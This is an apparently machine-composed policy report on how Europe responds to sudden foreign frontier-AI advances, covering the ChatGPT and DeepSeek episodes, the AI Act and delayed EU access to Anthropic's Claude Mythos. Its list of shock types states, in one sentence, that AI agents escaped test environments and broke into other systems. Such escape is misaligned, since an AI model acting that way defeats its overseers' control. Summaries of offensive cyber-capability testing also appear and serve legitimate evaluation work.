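# How European governments should respond to a sudden foreign advance in frontier AI

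## What a sudden foreign AI advance means for Europe, and who can act

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and Europeans mostly use them as customers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that ranks models on an index of their capabilities, the most capable model has always been American since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Europe (here the EU institutions, the member states and, where relevant, the United Kingdom) therefore tends to learn of a major advance only after it has happened. Officials must then determine within days whether the new system endangers European networks, whether European firms can use it, and which authority can act.

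Relying on weaker models does not remove the problem. In spring 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, convened an expert forum. More than 100 experts contributed to the findings in the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts called non-frontier models an "imperfect substitute" for the best ones, which foreign companies control. This is their view, not the Commission's official position.

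### Four kinds of shock

A shock, in what follows, is a sudden foreign advance in AI capability, a sudden loss of access to it, or a serious foreign AI safety incident. The events since 2022 fall into four kinds:

- Published capability: a developer releases a powerful system to everyone at once, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, which briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).
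- Withheld capability: a developer builds something it considers too dangerous for general release, as the American company Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.
- Withdrawn access: a government or company cuts off a system that people already use, as when an American export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026.
- Escaped system: an AI system gets out of its developer's control, as AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did when they left their test environments and broke into other computer systems.

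An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An export control is a government order that restricts the supply of a technology to foreign countries or persons.

These kinds of advance call for different responses. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. European governments had no one to bargain with and could only adapt. With Mythos, they could bargain with Anthropic, which shared the model with chosen defenders of software through a programme named Glasswing. This arrangement, in which selected organisations use a powerful model under set conditions, is called structured access, and the difficulty for a European government is being selected.

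One kind of advance can also turn into another. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months. On an optimistic reading, this lag gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has the same capability. CEPS adds that much depends on who counts as a defender. A European bank or hospital without early access gets no benefit from the lag but faces the same deadline.

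Sudden withdrawal is the exception in a generally open market. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States, or never, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. This record helps to explain why dependence caused so little alarm. But the data end just before the June export order, and good commercial access in the past is weak evidence about what a foreign government will do.

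### Europe's position in numbers

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is the scarcest input. The venture capital firm Atomico estimates that Europe has 7% of the world's supply, against 72% for the United States, in the annual survey that Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) covers. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, puts the EU's share below 5% in a plan he presented on 30 November 2026, according to Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. Part of the difference may be geography, since Atomico's figure is for Europe, while Snabe's, in that account, is for the EU alone and so leaves out data centres in the UK and Norway.

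The often-repeated estimate that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity is less well supported than its repetition suggests. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts Europe at about 5% and the United States at roughly 75%. In June 2026, a group of AI policy thinkers gave figures of 5% and 80%, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*. The same group wrote the scenario Europe 2031, whose *Compute Forecast* states that the 5% is an assumption, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The forecast's list of European AI data centres adds up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world already had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, so Europe's share would be under 7%, and lower still once the year's growth is counted. The list may miss some sites, but it gives no reason to think that 5% is too low.

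A region's estimated share of world compute can also depend on the unit. Forecasters measure compute either in electrical power or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips draw more power for the same output. Europe and the United States buy the same hardware, so the choice of unit barely affects the comparison between them.

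Other estimates are based on chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else, including Europe. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, estimate that Europe had 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026 and the United States had 1.4 million. These totals must leave out most of the world's chips, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Still, the ratio of about one to eleven is close to Atomico's seven to seventy-two.

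The shares mostly reflect where machines are located rather than who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American company's data centre in France raises Europe's share without giving a European government control over the models that run there. Snabe's target of 15% of world compute by 2030 is also unclear about whether it refers to location or ownership.

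Europe produces few notable AI models. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five and Europe two, one French and one British, according to Stanford HAI. The numbers come from a database in which Epoch AI's staff select models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for frequent citation. Stanford HAI warns that the database is not exhaustive and that the totals change as Epoch AI adds models. The figures in Snabe's plan, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, are 59 for the United States, 35 for China and again two for Europe, including the UK. The larger totals may reflect a later version of the database. Both counts give a modest model the same weight as a world-leading one.

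The time lag is a more useful measure for a government facing a shock. RAND Europe estimated that European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. The best European model now is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first among those from outside the United States and China. It scored 38 on the firm's index, behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

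In a televised debate on AI on 4 December 2026, the French politician Marine Le Pen said Mistral was six to eight months behind American AI. The technology site Frandroid checked her claim and put the lag at 8 to 10.5 months, in an analysis that appears in HeadTopics' *Mistral AI : Le retard sur l'IA américaine confirmé*. Frandroid looked up when a closed American model first reached 85, the score of Mistral's Large 4 on Frandroid's own combined scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.2 had come within about a point in December 2025. Frandroid seems to have measured the lag up to Large 4's release in the autumn. If so, the gap has widened since and will keep widening until Mistral releases a successor. American closed models broke the scale's record nine times in 2026, while Mistral released one large model.

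Mistral is nonetheless pitching Large 4 to European businesses that fear losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A model eight or ten months old is a poor response to a new offensive capability, but it may be adequate for a company whose supplier has just cut it off.

Europe trails in AI investment as it does in compute. EU start-ups attract 6% of the world's venture funding for AI, according to RAND Europe, and Snabe's plan puts the share of private AI investment at 5–6%. More hopefully, Atomico's survey found that European investment in computing and AI companies roughly doubled to €17 billion, according to TecnoAndroid's *Startup tech europee, nel 2026 record di 40mila nuovi fondatori* (2026), but their American counterparts raised about €245 billion, 14 times as much. Venture figures also leave out what large companies spend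 from their own revenue. American technology firms spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure, whereas the EU's flagship plan comes to €200 billion over several years, much of it repackaged money, as Semafor notes.

### Who can do what

The EU treaties divide power by subject, and AI involves most of those subjects. The Commission is strongest on trade and the single market. It negotiates trade agreements for all 27 member states and proposes the common rules for selling products across the Union. It also supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and has been able to enforce the rules for those models since 2 August 2026. A foreign company that offers such a model in the EU is therefore subject to the Commission's supervision, even if its home government objects.

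Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone, and the AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The intelligence services that would assess, for example, a withheld model's ability to break into power grids answer to national governments. RAND Europe's researchers found no clear mechanisms for joint action in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and say the EU's habit of deciding by consensus slows it down in a crisis.

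Member states also hold most of the practical means to respond. They choose their own energy sources and run the queues for connecting data centres to the grid. Their budgets are far larger than the EU's, which is about 1% of their combined national income. EU law sets a common list of sensitive goods, but national authorities decide on each export licence, so the Dutch government licenses the chip-making machines of ASML, the Dutch firm with a monopoly on the most advanced kind. The Commission can threaten a trade response on behalf of the Union, but it cannot grant or refuse those licences.

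ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, advises governments, gathers and shares information about software flaws and incidents, and helps national response teams work together. It has no power to make a foreign developer hand over a model for testing. When a new system is good at finding flaws, ENISA can spread warnings, but national teams and the software's owners fix them.

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and runs its own trade policy, export controls and AI policy. The AI Act reaches British companies only when they do business in the EU market. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, while similar capacity is still emerging on the continent, according to RAND Europe. The EU's AI Office has a focused mandate and a limited budget, and Germany does not take part in key international forums on AI safety. The European government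 that knows most about foreign models is therefore outside the EU, which has the broadest legal power over the companies that sell them, and neither can make up for what the other lacks without an agreement to share.

### Three families of response

Regulatory responses set conditions that foreign developers must meet to do business in Europe. Industrial responses fund European compute, models and skills, so that Europe has its own to fall back on. Coordinating responses are agreements among governments and with developers about who shares information, who gets access and who acts in an emergency.

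Most serious proposals mix the three. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as a global safety baseline, which is regulation. It also proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough compute to train frontier-scale models. This industrial project would also serve as a basis for partnerships with other countries. Such partners are often middle powers, countries that are important in AI or its supply chain but have no leading developer, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

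The industrial proposals reflect a disagreement about technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain, choose and control critical technology without depending on one foreign government's consent. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned on 30 November 2026 that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. She wants Europe to develop its own capabilities from chips to models, and pointed to seven planned AI gigafactories. Snabe, standing beside her, proposed building only enough European capacity to preserve a choice of suppliers, rather than pursuing every part of the supply chain. Several reliable foreign suppliers might be enough if sovereignty means having a choice, but if it means ownership, Europe must first close its gaps in compute and money.

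In most of these cases the foreign power is also an ally. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, the June export order came from Washington, and the UK and 23 of the 27 EU member states belong to NATO with the United States. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, is the main exception. An alliance gives European governments contacts and a habit of sharing secrets, which they lack with Beijing. It also makes retaliation risky, because the same governments depend on American protection. Europe has leverage, meaning things another country needs that it could withhold or offer in a negotiation, but RAND Europe judges that geopolitical sensitivities limit its use.

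## ChatGPT and DeepSeek: the first two shocks

ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 were both released publicly. Both times, a national privacy regulator acted first, and the EU institutions followed with a larger but much slower response. Enough time has passed to judge the results.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to anyone, on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which the country where a company has its main European office normally takes the lead in supervising it. OpenAI had no European office at the time, so the Garante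 could act alone.

OpenAI responded to the order by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records, and told the Garante that it was ready to cooperate. The radio station Hit 96.7 reported that Matteo Salvini, Italy's transport minister, called the order excessive, thought it hypocritical because nearly every online service raises privacy questions, and warned that it could harm Italian business.

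On 12 April, the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the regulator's conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to people in Italy before they signed up. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or its own "legitimate interest". It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. It also had to start asking users their age immediately, and plan a stronger system that would shut out children under 13 by the end of September.

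OpenAI had to meet most of these conditions by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline in Italy, and Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI as "excited" to welcome its Italian users back. The Garante acknowledged the improvements in a statement carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2023).

The Garante moved quickly because it already had a personal data law to apply. Its remit did not cover whether a chatbot might help a criminal or how its maker should test the next one, and none of the conditions concerned what ChatGPT could do.

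### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

Those wider questions were left to the AI Act, which was already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended on a system's use. Software that sorts job applicants would face strict rules, for instance, and a spam filter would face light ones. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted badly into this scheme.

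ChatGPT's rapid adoption surprised European policymakers and led them to change the AI Act significantly, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). But some governments had seen the problem earlier. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that France proposed a definition of general-purpose AI in 2022, while it chaired the Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. The Council included general-purpose systems in its official position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, which was too soon for the chatbot to have been the reason.

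The European Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Two of its committees approved them on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Makers of systems like GPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2023).

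Then, in a joint paper of 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for a code of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models, with penalties only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Parliament wanted the obligations in the law.

Both positions had merit. A duty on the model applies however harmless its eventual use, and it burdens a start-up more than Google. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it or repair its flaws, so a law that covers only applications puts the duty on the party least able to meet it.

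The three governments also had companies to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traced their position to the French start-up Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 22 employees, yet it met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its lobbying papers argued for regulating only applications, a position Berlin took up. This is good evidence that the companies had access, but weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind, because Paris and Berlin already wanted national AI champions.

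Negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes its two tiers of rules. Developers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and summarise their training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the Commission. As *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

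Corporate Europe Observatory saw this as a victory for the industry, because negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations and only GPT-4 then met the threshold. The complaint is fair for ordinary models, but Parliament kept binding duties for the largest ones, which are the models that cause a shock. The European firms that had lobbied hardest won light rules for models the size of their own, while the heavier rules fell on American firms.

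France held out longest against the AI Act. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France thought the computing threshold too low and the copyright rule too broad. The French government agreed on 2 February 2024, when the 27 governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France had obtained regular updates to the threshold and a mention of business secrecy. Later that month Mistral, whose backers had argued that the Act would make a sovereign European industry impossible, announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

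### DeepSeek's R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, which few Europeans had heard of, published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests it scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full only the month before. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 27 January the shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value.

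Much of the alarm came from the belief that DeepSeek had built the model for less than $6 million. The number comes from the company's technical report on V3, the general model that it later turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls.

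DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not its earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later work that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the cost of that later work at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. By that estimate, setting up a laboratory like DeepSeek's would cost about ninety times the $5.6 million.

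A fairer comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls on China, but if his figure is right, DeepSeek's run cost perhaps several times less. The larger ratios in the press came from comparing the cost of one run with another company's whole budget.

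### Blocking an app whose model anyone can download

The Garante blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release (Chiara, 2025). DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company in May to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June 2025, under the EU's law on online platforms. The law required the two companies to examine the report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

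OpenAI had settled with the Garante within a month because it wanted to keep its Italian customers. DeepSeek had less reason to comply, so the regulators could only try to block its service.

Blocking DeepSeek's chatbot did not keep out its R1 model, because R1 is open-weight and a European company could run it on its own machines without sending any data to China. This was good for privacy, perhaps better than an agreement with DeepSeek would have been. But if R1 had been dangerous, blocking the chatbot would have done nothing to contain it.

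### What the €200 billion consisted of

Three weeks after R1's release, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced an effort to raise €200 billion for AI. The timing made it look like Europe's answer to DeepSeek, although the French government had been planning the summit since long before R1 came out. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) traced the €200 billion from the speech into law and showed that it combines very different kinds of money.

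| Part of the total | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | A pledge by private companies and investors |
| The Commission's InvestAI contribution | €50 billion | An announced target |
| Of this, for AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Grants and guarantees, plus the private investment they are meant to attract |
| Set aside in EU law by January 2026 | up to €4.12 billion | Money from three existing EU programmes |

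The last line is the EU's own firm commitment, about 2% of the headline figure. All of it comes from money the EU had already budgeted for its research, digital and network infrastructure programmes. It buys as many chips as new money would, but leaves less for other projects under those programmes.

EU law caps the Union's share at 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it. At that cap, €4.12 billion could support about €24 billion of capital spending. National budgets would supply at least another €4.12 billion and private partners up to €16 billion, and the private partners would also pay all the running costs. The €20 billion for gigafactories is therefore a plausible total, but most of it, and all of the €150 billion, depends on companies that had not yet committed.

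### Did Europe draw the wrong lesson?

The scenario *Europe 2031* argues that Europeans took R1 as proof that catching up is cheap and that compute barely matters. In its view, efficiency and compute multiply each other, because developers with more chips find more efficient methods more easily. It adds that DeepSeek's own progress is limited because China cannot import some chips.

The scenario's summary names no government or official who concluded that compute barely matters, and the main EU document of the time suggests that officials there believed the opposite. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published two months after the summit, accepted that new methods had made models more efficient but said that frontier AI "still requires vast amounts of computing and data capacity". It proposed gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, four times as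 many as the largest machines in the EU's existing network.

Others argued for open-source AI. Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian official, wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the "DeepSeek moment" showed its value, particularly for a challenger. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Back to the future* (2025) urged the EU to reserve much of its new computing capacity for training open models.

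The charge is stronger against the size of the response, because a government can believe that compute matters and still commit too little to obtain it. Ilves thought that €20 billion for gigafactories was negligible compared with American and Chinese spending. ECFR added that the plan would not solve shortages of energy and chips, and that Europe would have to buy its AI chips from American companies, whose exports Washington could restrict.

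DeepSeek's methods made it much cheaper to reach a level of capability that someone else had already reached, and cheaper still to use a model at that level. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. To make R1, DeepSeek had the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforced whatever led to correct ones. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's output, the smallest of which could run on a laptop.

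Leading in AI remained expensive. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, American developers can use it too, especially when its inventor has published it. If they had eleven times as many chips as Europeans before, they still do, and they can use the saved computing for a better model. Developers also need chips for the experiments that find such methods, and the $5.6 million figure left out the cost of those experiments. Reasoning models need more chip time for every answer because they work through long chains of steps. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was.

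Later results fit this account. Chinese developers did not overtake the Americans after R1 briefly caught up, though they have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute.

But compute cannot fully explain Europe's position. By the Europe 2031 group's own estimates, China has only about as much total computing power as Europe, yet the best Chinese open models score higher than Mistral's. Part of the reason may be who owns the chips. More chips in Europe will not produce a European DeepSeek if no European laboratory can use them.

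### The results by late 2026

Italy's block on ChatGPT led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian regulator, the Garante, with forcing these changes. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the case belonged with Ireland's regulator from February 2024, when that regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish company as its European base. As of March 2026,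 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. A national regulator could therefore act fast against a company with no European office, but it could lose the power to decide the case once the company opened one.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took much longer and have lasted better. The Commission could not enforce them until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. The rules give the EU legal power over American developers that it would not have if the three governments had got their way in November 2023.

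Italy was still blocking DeepSeek in March 2026. The block kept the company's own service out of one national market, but anyone could still download R1 for free.

The gigafactories are the least advanced. In April 2025 the Commission promised a formal call for bids by the end of the year. Open Future was still waiting for it in February 2026, and all seven gigafactories were only plans at the end of November.

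## Claude Mythos: a dangerous capability that Europe could not test

Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public when it announced the model in April 2026, so European governments had to ask the company for access to find out how dangerous it was. The British government published test results within a week, while the EU waited five months.

### The announcement of 7 April

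On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a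 machine. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, and would first develop safeguards to block a model's most dangerous outputs. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before other developers built a comparable model. All eleven launch partners were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received access, and some may have been European. The company had discussed the model with US officials and offered to help "local, state, and federal representatives" assess such risks, but it named no European government.

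Europe still gained from Glasswing, because a fix to Linux or a web browser protects European users as much as American ones. But the members scanned the software they maintained or relied on. Nobody would scan a European bank's ageing in-house system unless the bank had the model or hired someone who did. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that by May leading American banks had access but European banks did not. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that could weaken Europe's technological sovereignty.

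Press reports often run the different Mythos models together, but European bodies did not all get the same one.

| Model | When it appeared | Who could use it | European testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Glasswing members | UK AISI, by 13 April |
| Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | After 30 June, only approved American organisations at first | ENISA, by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | A restricted group; from October, security professionals whom Anthropic approves | None confirmed by 10 September |

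Anthropic also sold Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards from Mythos 5.

### UK AISI's tests and their limits

The UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on 13 April. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. One kind is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

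These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. UK AISI had therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would perform against industrial equipment.

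The ranges were easier than most real targets. They had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it was inside a network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. However, the tests may understate the model's ability, because UK AISI capped the computation for each attempt and performance was still improving at the cap.

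In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, although it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

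### Britain's first two weeks

Two days after the results came out, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), they reported that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had previously assessed. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief, Richard Horne, published his own letter in the Financial Times, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The following week, the communications regulator Ofcom also cited the tests in a letter to operators of essential services.

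The ministers overstated one finding when they wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", which a reader could take to mean AI in general. UK AISI's measurement was narrower. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it more exactly as the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete without human help.

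Kendall and Jarvis said that companies should defend themselves against AI-driven attacks with the same measures that experts already recommend against ordinary ones. A government without access to the model could have given the same advice. But the tests let ministers base their warning on their own institute's findings instead of the claims of a company promoting its product. The findings also gave ministers a reason to stress basic security measures, because the systems that the tests showed Mythos Preview could attack were badly defended.

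### The EU's five months

Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe in the week of the British results. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office had regular contact with Anthropic because the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission would not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

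Anthropic declined to attend a hearing of the European Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks with the company had not led to access, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 11 May the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had been trying for weeks and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to demand access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

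OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in a letter in May. He said that AI laboratories should not be the "sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer also made commercial sense, because OpenAI's main rival was keeping the same customers waiting. ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It then received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September.

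The contrast with Anthropic is smaller than the dates suggest, because OpenAI released Astra in September, whereas Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. Access to a released product after a week's wait is a smaller concession than access to a withheld one.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Over that weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Before ENISA could start, the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to settle how much access the American company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic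 opens Mythos*.

They were still negotiating in June when the American export order took Mythos 5 offline everywhere. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Its access covered defensive use only and excluded Mythos 5.1, the newest version. UK AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview within days, did not get 5.1 either, according to one unnamed person in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme for security professionals that included Mythos 5.1, and moved existing Glasswing members into it. This should give ENISA access to 5.1, but it is unclear whether the agency has received it.

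### Why Britain had access first

Anthropic has not explained its choices and declined to comment in September. The evidence consists of what officials and unnamed sources told reporters, and it supports some explanations much better than others.

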